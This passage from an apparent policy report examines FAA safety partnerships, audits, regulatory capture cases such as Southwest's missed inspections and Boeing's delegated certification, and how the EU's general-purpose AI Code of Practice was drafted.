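| Date | Airlines taking part | Flight recordings | Share of US airline operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 11 | under 1 million | not given |
| January 2013 | 44 | over 9 million | 95% |
| March 2020 | 45 | over 31 million | "vast majority" |
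| September 2020 | 41 | not given | 99% |

The number of airlines is a slightly misleading measure because airlines merge, and only six of the 11 that belonged in 2007 were still members in 2013. The share of operations is a better measure, but it can overstate how much data ASIAS has. The 95 per cent in 2013 covered airlines that supplied any kind of confidential data, but ASIAS had flight recordings for only about 41 per cent of operations.

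MITRE thought that sample was large enough to represent US airlines as a whole. It was more worried about particular airlines and aircraft types that were missing altogether, some of which made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. The examples in the DOT Office of Inspector General audit are all small propeller aircraft, and the auditors noted that equipping older or smaller aircraft for the programme may cost too much.

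Congress had ordered the audit after another propeller aircraft, operated by Colgan Air, stalled and crashed in New York state in February 2009. The NTSB noted that Colgan had no working FOQA programme and might have benefited from other airlines' information about the same aircraft type.

Supporters argue that airlines will tell a neutral custodian things they would never tell a regulator that can penalize them. An airline that reports a problem to the FAA risks a penalty and bad publicity, while a competitor that keeps quiet looks safer than it is. If MITRE holds the data and publishes only averages, reporting a problem no longer puts an airline at a disadvantage. The FAA says that the information in ASIAS "historically has not been available" to it. NATA (2025), an aviation trade association, made a similar argument for protecting voluntarily shared data.

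I find this plausible, partly because participants held out for protections before they shared sensitive data. Rosenkrans reported that even with these rules, recruiters in business aviation met operators who feared misuse of their data. But the growth in membership doesn't prove that the neutral custodian caused it. After the Colgan crash, the FAA publicly urged airlines to set up FOQA and ASAP programmes, which probably brought in some airlines that would otherwise have waited. Nobody has run a comparable US pool that inspectors could search, so it is hard to say how much information would be lost if inspectors could search this one.

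### What the auditors found in 2013 and 2021

The need to keep airlines' trust justifies hiding their names, but the FAA also withheld national averages from its own inspectors, which was the main complaint in the 2013 audit. The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts at 26 FAA field offices, and about half replied. Of the 292 respondents who knew something about ASIAS, 74 per cent said that access to national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. More than a third of all respondents had never heard of the system or didn't know what it could do.

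The FAA headquarters office that would have written inspection guidance also told the auditors that it could not properly identify emerging national trends without the FOQA and ASAP data. ASIAS officials replied that the data were too confidential to give that office direct access.

The FAA had promised to fix this long before. After an earlier audit in 2009, it said that it would have a way to pass trends from employee reports to inspectors by December 2010. By 2013 it had moved the date to December 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA:

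1. name the office responsible for distributing de-identified trends;
2. give inspectors and headquarters staff protected access to them, on a regular schedule;
3. issue guidance on how inspectors should use them;
4. let inspectors comment on the information they receive about CAST's measures, and say how often it will arrive.

The FAA agreed with all four recommendations. It asked the auditors to close the first, saying that its accident investigation and prevention office was already responsible for identifying trends. The auditors declined to close it without more evidence. In response to the second, the FAA promised to identify useful trends by September 2014. It had also sent airline inspectors a summary of CAST's main risks and remedies in June 2013, but the summary did not contain the trend data the auditors wanted.

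The auditors and the FAA also gave different figures for what ASIAS had achieved. The auditors attributed five of CAST's 76 safety enhancements to confidential ASIAS data, while the FAA replied that the programme had helped it adopt 16 major safety initiatives. New measures that CAST had recently adopted may explain some of the gap.

Seven years later, and a decade after the first deadline, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the FAA still did not give inspectors access to national trends. The FAA had accepted in 2013 that the trends would help inspectors. It could withhold figures for very small groups and release the rest, which would address the possible objection that a trend for a rare aircraft type could expose the only airline that flies it.

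The FAA also fell behind schedule in making ASIAS predictive. It wants the system to identify risks before they cause an accident or even an incident, and its 2013 plan scheduled work on the necessary tools through 2018. As of 2021, the FAA did not expect to integrate them fully until 2025.

The 2021 auditors also found that the FAA lacked a robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. CAST had published a formula for ranking remedies, but a weak process for ranking requests may matter more, because analysts will not find remedies for a hazard they never study. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA*, the NTSB later concluded that limited access to and use of data on close encounters had hindered efforts to identify hazards before the January 2025 collision near Washington.

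In 2021 the auditors recommended that the FAA set priorities, give inspectors better data, and explain the purpose of the non-confidential parts of ASIAS. The FAA again agreed with all three recommendations and gave completion dates.

### A national team above CAST and ASIAS

A new body, officially named the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), now directs both programmes. That name appears in the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) and in USAST's *Welcome to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team*. The ASIAS website calls it the "Aerospace" Safety Team, perhaps through confusion with the team's database, the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry.

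The team existed by 1 August 2025, when the FAA published its notice, but neither the notice nor the team's pages give a founding date. The team grew out of the ASIAS executive board. According to USAST, CAST had gathered nearly 100 experts from government and industry, who recommended better governance of ASIAS and a common framework for the separate safety teams.

The team has two chairs, one from industry and one FAA employee chosen by the agency's head. It brings ASIAS together with CAST and the teams for general aviation (mostly private and business flying), helicopters and drones. These teams still develop voluntary safety enhancements, but USAST coordinates and directs their work through the registry.

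An ASIAS working group first assesses a possible hazard. It shares its findings with a safety assurance team, which decides whether to enter the issue in the registry and study it further. USAST then prioritizes the issue and may assign it to a sector team such as CAST. The registry records the hazard, its possible effects and any remedies, so that the helicopter team, for example, can see a problem that airlines have already found.

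An issue must affect several parts of aviation, or several organisations within one part. It must also meet one of four tests:

- existing procedures appear inadequate;
- the risk appears elevated and nobody has completed a system-level assessment;
- an urgent or imminent change could weaken existing protections;
- the issue is, or could become, highly visible.

The last test allows an issue onto the list because of publicity, even if the danger is small. That may help maintain public confidence, but it could also take analysts away from less visible hazards. The tests also don't rank the issues that qualify, which was the weakness the auditors identified in 2021.

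Previously, the executive board controlled the data and CAST chose the remedies. Putting both under one leadership should shorten the time between a finding and a remedy. It also gives a single group of officials and industry representatives more control over which hazards get attention.

The FAA's 2025 notice proposed to use Part 193 to protect the information that this group receives. The agency has since made the order final, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information on whether companies have carried out recommended measures. The protection may last indefinitely, but it excludes possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse.

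In its proposal, the FAA argued that early information may be incomplete or unreliable, and that companies will hesitate to submit it if the public might see it before anyone has checked it. This is a fair concern, since an unfounded report could damage a manufacturer. But the proposal protected submissions from disclosure until USAST had validated and approved them and included them in its safety communications. If the team wrongly dismissed a real hazard, the public might never learn that anyone had raised it. The FAA could still release de-identified information to explain a change in its rules or policies.

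## The case that partnership weakens enforcement

Under CAST and ASIAS, the public has to trust the FAA to act on information that the public can't see. Critics point to cases in which the FAA learned of a danger from a company and did very little about it. Their best evidence comes from narrower partnerships, in which a single airline or manufacturer deals with the officials who oversee it.

### How cooperation could turn into leniency

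The FAA gives each large airline its own team of inspectors, so the same inspectors and managers deal with each other for years. This helps inspectors learn how the airline's maintenance system works. It also makes penalties awkward, because an inspector will soon need the same managers' help, while the passengers who benefit from the penalty will probably never hear of it.

Inspectors also depend on the airline for information. *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet* (Mills, Koliba and Reiss, 2018) explains that the FAA's roughly 4,000 inspectors could not collect all the detailed data needed for its risk-based inspections. The agency therefore offers airlines and their employees lighter treatment in return for reports. Once it relies on those reports, it may lose information if it punishes an airline.

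Inspectors' career ties to airlines add to the pressure to be lenient. An inspector may have worked for an airline or may hope to, and even one who doesn't want an airline job may give a former colleague the benefit of the doubt.

An agency can also come to see airlines as its customers. In 2003 the FAA began a Customer Service Initiative, which defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates, other services or information. Passengers rarely ask the FAA for anything, so the initiative mostly served airlines, repair stations and other businesses. Under that definition, an airline's complaint about a strict inspector looks like a report of bad service.

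These pressures can work without bribes or bad faith. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that the conditions that encourage cooperation between a firm and its regulator also encourage capture. In their game, the firm may comply or evade, and the regulator may be flexible or strict. If the two meet only once, the firm does best by evading and the regulator by punishing every breach it can find. If they expect to keep meeting, each can reward the other's cooperation and retaliate when it stops, so they may settle on compliance and flexibility, which leaves both better off. But a long relationship also lets them settle on a worse bargain, in which the regulator overlooks real violations and avoids conflict in return.

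### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check the fuselages of older 737s for cracks. The directive in force in 2007 required certain models to be inspected every 4,500 flights once they had flown 35,000. An airline that misses such an inspection must ground the aircraft immediately, and an FAA inspector who learns of the lapse must make sure it does.

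Southwest Airlines discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed some of these inspections. The next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, who was in charge of overseeing its maintenance. It first thought 100 aircraft might be affected, then reported 47, and later settled on 46. The Transportation Department's Inspector General testified that these aircraft had flown in violation of the directive for up to nine months, making more than 60,000 flights and carrying an estimated six million passengers (Scovel, 2008, *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*).

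The supervisor did not order Southwest to ground the aircraft. Instead he encouraged it to use the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP), in which an airline that reports its own violation receives an administrative letter instead of a fine. The programme has conditions:

- the violation must not appear intentional or suggest that the airline is unqualified to operate;
- the airline must stop the violation at once and report it before the FAA finds out some other way;
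- it must propose a comprehensive fix, with a schedule and a follow-up audit.

Southwest made its formal disclosure on 19 March and stated that it was now complying with the directive, but it kept flying some of the aircraft until 23 March. Between its first call to the FAA and that date, the affected aircraft made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several of the aircraft landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When it did inspect them, it found cracks in five aircraft.

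On 22 March an FAA inspector at Chicago's Midway airport saw a mechanic repairing a crack in an aircraft that he believed was on Southwest's list. A colleague told him that the supervisor had allowed the airline to keep flying. Southwest officials later confirmed that they had the supervisor's verbal permission.

An FAA review team concluded in April that Southwest had knowingly operated unairworthy aircraft and that the supervisor had condoned it. The FAA moved him to another office. In a later review he admitted that he had been wrong, but said he had felt that grounding the aircraft would have "negative consequences for the FAA". The agency did not begin enforcement action against Southwest until November, when it also first obtained the aircraft's registration numbers.

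The FAA took an inspector who had raised concerns off oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint against him. Nobody substantiated the complaint, which the supervisor reportedly said had come from a Southwest representative.

According to Mills and colleagues, the inspector Charalambe Boutris took the matter in August 2007 to the House transportation committee and the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives whistleblowers' complaints. In February 2008 the committee's chairman asked the Inspector General to investigate. The FAA proposed a fine of more than $10 million in March, a year after Southwest's disclosure, and the committee held its hearing on 3 April. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in March 2009.

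### Whether Southwest had captured its overseers

The FAA had ample warning. One of the whistleblowers had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with safety directives in 2003, but the supervisor blocked his attempt to review the whole fleet. A review in December 2005 found five cases in which the supervisor had sent Southwest a letter of concern, which requires no correction, when he should have begun enforcement. Scovel's investigators found no evidence that the FAA acted on these findings.

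In September 2006 one of the supervisor's inspectors left the FAA, and two weeks later he started work at Southwest. He became the airline's liaison with his old office and managed its compliance with safety directives and its voluntary disclosures. So when Southwest reported the missed inspections in March 2007, the manager responsible for its disclosures had recently worked for the supervisor who accepted the report.

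Under the strict definition of capture used earlier, the industry itself must steer the regulator, and there is some evidence that Southwest did. Drawing on the House committee's hearing, Mills and colleagues write that Southwest's maintenance officials asked the supervisor to replace Boutris with someone friendlier. They also report that, according to phone records, some FAA inspectors told Southwest's maintenance staff about coming inspections so that the airline could disclose violations first. If this is right, the case looks like weak capture of one office, since the airline worked to soften the office's oversight and the office went along.

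How far the problem spread is less clear. In its reply to the Inspector General, the FAA blamed serious lapses by "some individuals" in the local and regional offices. PASS, the FAA inspectors' union, told the Senate that the whole agency was too close to airlines and that partnership programmes were open to misuse. An independent review team appointed by the Transportation Secretary came down between the two, finding a "remarkable degree of variation in regulatory ideologies" among field staff, according to NATA's *Independent Report Released On FAA's Approach To Safety* (2008). If inspectors differ that much, one lenient office doesn't show that the whole agency is lenient, but an airline's treatment depends too heavily on who oversees it.

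After the Southwest scandal, the FAA ordered its offices to check how other airlines were complying with safety directives. In April 2008 inspectors checked 17 of American Airlines' MD-80 aircraft and found that 16 did not comply with one of the directives. American grounded its whole MD-80 fleet and cancelled 3,100 flights in four days. This shows that compliance problems went beyond Southwest and that the FAA could still be strict when Congress was watching, but not that the FAA inspectors overseeing American had been protecting it.

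### The Inspector General's June 2008 report

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) described the FAA's relationship with Southwest as "overly collaborative". The auditors' most telling evidence was that Southwest had repeated its violations, breaching four directives eight times since December 2006. Scovel testified that the FAA had accepted five of the eight into the disclosure programme. Each disclosure was supposed to include a fix for the underlying cause. For the missed fuselage inspections, Southwest proposed to counsel the staff concerned and add one employee to the team, and the supervisor accepted this without recording any review.

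The FAA had also fallen behind on ordinary inspections. It had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999, although reviews were due every five years. When the airline made its disclosure, the local office had 21 key inspections overdue, and headquarters did not know.

The auditors also blamed the Customer Service Initiative, which treated airlines as customers. They thought this had done unintended but pervasive damage to oversight, and they asked the FAA to commit in writing to treating the flying public as a primary beneficiary of inspections.

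This was one of eight recommendations. The FAA accepted six, including a second official's approval for every disclosure, checks on whether a fix addresses the cause, and a two-year cooling-off period before former inspectors can represent an airline they once inspected. It made the cooling-off period a binding rule in 2011.

The FAA rejected a proposal to rotate supervisory inspectors between offices. It said forcing families to move was impractical and that moving a third of its principal inspectors each year would cost $12 million, or $27 million with managers included. The auditors replied that the FAA could at least look for offices that had grown too close to an airline and reassign the people involved. FlightGlobal reported that a House bill would have required rotation every five years.

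The FAA only partly accepted the last recommendation, for an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns. It offered an internal reporting system instead, which the auditors called unacceptable because it added another process to a chain that had already failed. Congress created a whistleblower office in 2012.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In delegated certification, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees make official findings on its behalf, such as whether a part meets the safety rules. The agency has relied on some form of delegation for decades because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail of a new airliner. Since 2009, the FAA has authorised a unit inside Boeing to make these findings. Boeing pays the unit's members, who have to find faults in products their employer wants to sell.

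Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published in September 2020, is a report on the crashes by the majority staff of the House transportation committee. The staff found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of the test, and the staff found no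 sign that any of them told the FAA.

The same staff obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the delegated employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. The staff also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, including one over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

Another explanation for part of this is that Boeing deceived the FAA. In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA officials who were evaluating MCAS. A regulator that depends on a company's information cannot easily protect itself against lies. But delegation was supposed to provide the FAA with people inside Boeing who knew what was going on, and those people did know about the simulator test. The information stopped with them, perhaps because they worked for Boeing.

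Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but tried to make the delegated employees less dependent on Boeing. The Act requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated unit and to assign FAA advisers to the unit. It prohibits managers from interfering with members' work and requires manufacturers to disclose certain safety-critical information. For critical systems, the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the findings that depend on them.

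On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had opened the plug during production to allow a repair, and the company delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that the cause of the accident was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts and recording the removals. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor, because the agency had not made Boeing deal with repeated failures in that process. Because the accident came from a manufacturing error rather than a design fault like MCAS, it does not show that the 2020 reforms to design approval failed. It is closer to the Southwest case,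 in which the FAA had seen the same kind of violation several times and had not insisted on a fix that worked.

Later evidence concerns delegation more directly. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The alleged pressure came after the new law had banned it. The FAA did bring the case, but later that month it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, a job the FAA had earlier taken back.

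### The defence, and what voluntary disclosure brings in

Defenders of CAST and ASIAS reply that both failures arose from one company's relationship with its overseers. An airline's competitors and its pilots' union are also members of CAST, so no airline can quietly arrange a favour with one official. ASIAS keeps confidential records away from the inspectors who might be tempted to overlook them. Investigators of the Southwest and Boeing failures did not trace either one to CAST or ASIAS.

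This is a good reply to anyone who treats Southwest as proof that CAST is captured, but it is weaker against a broader worry, because an industry can have a shared interest in avoiding expensive rules even when its members watch each other closely. The FAA has also applied the thinking behind its partnerships to ordinary enforcement. Since 2015 it has followed a "compliance philosophy", under which it prefers correcting problems to punishing them. *Philosophizing About Compliance* (Werfelman, 2018) reported a sharp drop in enforcement actions. John Duncan, an FAA official, told the Flight Safety Foundation that the policy gives the whole industry the protection that disclosure programmes first offered, and that it had improved communication and brought in the data needed to find and correct problems. The drop in enforcement is consistent with both his account and the critics', so it does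 little on its own to show which is right.

Defenders also argue that disclosure reveals violations that inspectors would miss. The Southwest case fits this argument, because the airline found and reported the missed inspections itself when the FAA had not examined the relevant system for years. But a whistleblower had been asking for that examination, and the FAA might have found the problem earlier if it had let him look. Southwest's disclosure was also incomplete. In March 2008 it found one more aircraft that had missed the same inspection, and only because the Inspector General's office had asked it to check its figures.

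Mills and Reiss (2014) argue in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms* that disclosures have a further benefit, because an inspector who works through one with an airline learns about the airline's safety culture as well as the facts of the violation. A company that quickly finds the cause of a mistake is probably safer than one that simply blames a mechanic, and a spot check of an aircraft is unlikely to reveal the difference.

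But a company needs a reason to disclose. Russell Mills told Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA* that without the threat of a fine there is no incentive. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that fixing a problem costs $300,000, the fine for it would be $5 million, and the airline thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The expected fine for staying quiet is:

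**0.1 × $5 million = $500,000**

The airline saves money by disclosing the problem and fixing it. If inspections lapse and the chance of being caught falls to one in 50, the expected fine drops to $100,000, and staying silent is cheaper. This calculation leaves out a lot, since real airlines also care about crashes and their reputations. But it shows why overdue inspections and advance warnings were so damaging at Southwest, where they made it safer to stay quiet until an inspector was on the way.

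Cheap fixes also undermine the programme, because they let an airline disclose everything and correct very little. An airline compliance director told Mills and colleagues that his company was "strategic" about the corrections it proposed, and would not replace a computer system because of one known quirk. That may be sensible, but the FAA needs someone who can tell whether a problem is a quirk or a hazard.

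*The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, a later chapter by Mills and Reiss, uses Southwest to make a more cautious point. Firms and regulators need trust to share information, but trust can also lead a regulator to miss warning signs. The supervisor at Southwest seems to have trusted a former subordinate even as evidence of lapses accumulated.

Mills and colleagues conclude that the disclosure programmes seem to work well day to day, as long as the FAA keeps its inspections and its power to punish. Their conclusion deserves some weight because they interviewed both airline staff and inspectors. But they relied on 13 interviews and two observed meetings, and FAA headquarters helped them choose the offices and airlines. They did not compare accident or violation rates with and without disclosure. They also misdate the Southwest case to 2010 and count six cracked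 aircraft where the Inspector General found five, but neither error affects their argument.

Audits after the Southwest case suggest that the FAA improved airlines' disclosure reports before it dealt with the causes of violations. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight*, a 2014 audit of voluntary disclosure, found that the agency was better than before at ensuring that airlines' reports met the programme's requirements. However, the FAA still did not know the root causes of the violations, partly because it did not require airlines to identify or document them. A year later the office found inadequate controls in a separate disclosure programme for hazardous cargo, where the FAA could not be sure that airlines' fixes would prevent further violations.

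These failures had little to do with protecting the flow of information. GAO found in 2010 that fear of sanctions was one reason some carriers, especially smaller ones, stayed out of voluntary reporting, so harsher penalties might well discourage participation. But checking that a promised repair works needn't frighten anyone who reported honestly. It may even encourage reporting, since *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that voluntary systems depend on people believing that a report will produce a meaningful response.

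### When employees' reports become an amnesty

Unions have no part in the VDRP, but they help to run ASAP, the programme for reports by individual employees. At each airline, a committee of FAA, company and union representatives decides whether to accept a report and what correction to recommend. The members normally have to agree, but if they cannot agree on an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. Mills and colleagues think the union's presence makes this programme sturdier, because it discourages the airline from deceiving the FAA and the FAA from using the reports as a trap.

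The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) describes a case that raises doubts about enforcement under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). In January 2006, an engine killed a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, while two pilots were running it so that he could trace an oil leak. The pilots reported the accident to ASAP within 24 hours, and the committee accepted the report. The pilots received warning letters, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty for the airline.

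The FAA inspector on the committee had once flown for that airline. He passed another inspector's confidential complaint about the decision to the airline and the union. The union was present throughout as a third party, but it represented the pilots whose conduct was in question.

The auditors argued that ASAP should exclude accidents because the program exists to collect information that would otherwise stay hidden, and the NTSB already investigates accidents. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid in a report made within a day than in an interview with investigators. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the person who reports a fatal accident should also be protected from punishment.

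The FAA surveyed people involved in ASAP on whether others saw it as an amnesty. Half said yes in the 2005 financial year, 16 per cent in 2006 and 25 per cent in 2007. Delta's pilots left the programme in December 2006 because the airline required extra flight checks after some reports, and they did not return until January 2009. So employees may withdraw even when a report leads only to more training, which limits how far the FAA can tighten the rules.

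Follow-up was weak here too. The auditors found that problems such as missed checklist items recurred quarter after quarter without FAA inspectors flagging them. One airline's employees filed 310 reports in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed three improvements and did not describe the other reports. The auditors could not check whether committees had accepted other accidents because ASAP's confidentiality rules denied them access to the airlines' records.

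### Giving a third party some power

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for an overly comfortable relationship between regulator and firm is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into their dealings. The group would receive all the information available to the regulator, take part in negotiations between the two, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If the regulator ignored a serious violation, the group would know and could bring the case itself, so a firm would gain much less from befriending an official.

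The unions in CAST have some of these powers.

| Element of tripartism | What CAST's unions have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Information | CAST's confidential discussions and study results | The FAA's full inspection and enforcement records |
| A seat at the table | A say in choosing safety measures by consensus | A seat when the FAA and an airline settle a company's violation |
| Standing to act | The right to object within CAST | Any power from CAST to prosecute a violation |

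Besides a vote, unions bring the knowledge of pilots and mechanics, who see conditions that managers may prefer not to discuss and who, like passengers, have a personal interest in safety. On matters such as fatigue or maintenance staffing, a union has good reason to press for changes that an airline would find expensive. But union participation does not guarantee that such changes are adopted, and the crew rest proposal described earlier failed CAST's ranking although pilots' unions took part.

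Unions are also supposed to protect their members, so their interests may differ from passengers' when the sensible remedy is to retrain or punish a pilot, as the disputes over the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) show. Passengers have no representative on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

Mills and colleagues argue that involving either the inspectors' or the mechanics' union would likely have prevented the Southwest incident. A mechanics' representative might have refused to approve a disclosure that said the aircraft were no longer flying. But this is a guess, and in the El Paso case a committee with a union member still reached a questionable decision. The inspectors who went to Congress about Southwest did roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite want a public-interest group to do. They took the regulator's information to a body that could force the FAA to act, though only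 after the aircraft had flown.

Full tripartism would be hard to combine with ASIAS, because many airlines and pilots would presumably stop sharing their records if a passenger group could take the data to court. Ayres and Braithwaite also recognise that the group could be captured, or be so zealous that it wrecks useful cooperation. They propose making its position contestable, so that a rival group can replace it if it serves the public badly.

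A more modest version would give a passenger group a seat in CAST and access to de-identified findings, but no right to prosecute. The group could ask why a proposal failed or why the same hazard kept returning, with little risk of exposing any airline's secrets. It still couldn't intervene in a case like Southwest's, where the violation never went through CAST. Intervening would require someone outside the local office to see an airline's repeated disclosures and evidence that the promised fixes had worked.

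## How the EU Code was written and the case for joint drafting

Passenger groups have no say in what CAST decides, but the EU invited campaign groups, academics and copyright holders to contribute to its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, along with the companies that would have to follow it. The AI Office assigned the writing to 13 unpaid experts rather than to these participants. The experts produced three drafts and a final version in less than a year.

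### From the first call to the final text

The AI Office began by calling for participants and opening a public consultation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants, who have until 25 August to apply |
| 30 September 2024 | The plenary, the meeting of all participants, opens online |
| 23 October 2024 | The experts hold their first workshop with providers |
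| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board confirm that the Code is adequate |

The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The experts used these submissions and the October workshop to write their first draft, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Providers could therefore discuss the Code with the experts before a draft existed.

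The AI Office had planned to finish in nine months. The third draft came about three weeks late, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that the AI Act's deadline of 2 May had passed without a Code. The final text came ten weeks after that deadline and about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

This left little time between the last steps. On 17 July the AI Office invited providers to sign and promised to publish the first list of signatories on 1 August (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board did not confirm that the Code was adequate until 1 August (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). Companies that wanted to be on the first list therefore had to decide before they had official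 confirmation that signing would help them.

### Who held the pen

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) divided the plenary into four working groups, each with its own chairs and vice-chairs, whose main task was to turn everyone's comments into a draft. The Code was supposed to reflect the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework", so the chairs had grounds to reject even a popular suggestion if it would have weakened the Act.

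IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's list of the 13 people it chose:

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures to reduce those risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
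| Providers' internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is probably the best known. Peukert is a law professor with more than 25 years' experience in copyright, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. Rajkumar had recently co-founded the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, and Zacherl had helped build its technical teams.

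Candidates had to declare their interests and have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. None of the published biographies lists a current job at a large AI developer, although Zacherl had once worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

The experts were less independent of the AI Office, which selected them, oversaw the whole process, and was to propose the initial list of systemic risks. The Office would also help judge whether their text was adequate. The chairs wrote the text, but they had good reason to write something the Office would accept.

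The 13 chairs were unpaid, although the role involved weekly commitments and periods of intensive work, according to the call. This avoided one obvious conflict of interest, but it also meant that people with other jobs had to work through comments from hundreds of participants, some of whom worked for companies with large legal departments.

### Who took part, and how many

The AI Office checked every applicant against rules that differed by group. Providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Campaign groups and copyright holders' organisations had to be present there already and to show that they represented a wider group the Code would affect. Academics and independent experts could come from anywhere if they could prove relevant expertise, but they took part as individuals.

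The official counts of participants do not match. The Commission reported nearly 1,000 people at the opening plenary and still described the group as "around 1000 stakeholders" during drafting. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) put the figure at over 1,000. But that same day the AI Office thanked "1400+" stakeholders in a message that CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) also uses the higher number.

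The figures probably count different things. The lower one was originally the attendance at a single meeting, while the higher one seems to cover everyone involved at any stage. It might include the consultation, since nearly 1,000 attendees and almost 430 submissions add up to roughly 1,400, though that sum would double-count anyone who did both. The AI Office doesn't explain its total in the message, so "about a thousand" is the safer description of the group that discussed the drafts.

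The Commission's announcements list that group's members as model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts, but don't give the number in each category. National representatives and observers from public bodies around the world also attended.

The total number of participants is a poor measure of balance without a breakdown. A trade association representing dozens of companies may count the same as one academic. Participants could also join as many working groups as they liked, so the membership of the copyright group may have been quite different from that of the risk assessment group.

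### How participants could speak

Written comments were the main channel open to everyone. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) preserves the first-round form, which asked participants to rate individual measures, explain their ratings, suggest improvements and propose performance indicators. Each answer could run to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words. That was plenty for proposing new wording, but complicated technical objections had to be brief.

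The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. The AI Office counted more than 1,600 feedback responses across all three drafts, so the later rounds seem to have drawn more comment, if the office counted responses the same way each time.

The working groups also met online after each draft. Open discussion was impractical, since giving 1,000 people one minute each would take nearly 17 hours. For the first draft, the organisers planned to invite "a balanced set of stakeholders" from those interested to speak, according to EOC's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement. The announcement does not define "balanced". The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes a format in which the others could ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs'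 questions in interactive polls. Choosing the speakers gave the organisers some influence over which arguments the group heard in full.

Providers could use all these channels and also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes the format. The chairs led the discussion and asked questions, which might draw on the companies' consultation responses. Everyone spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised the whole plenary "high-level" minutes.

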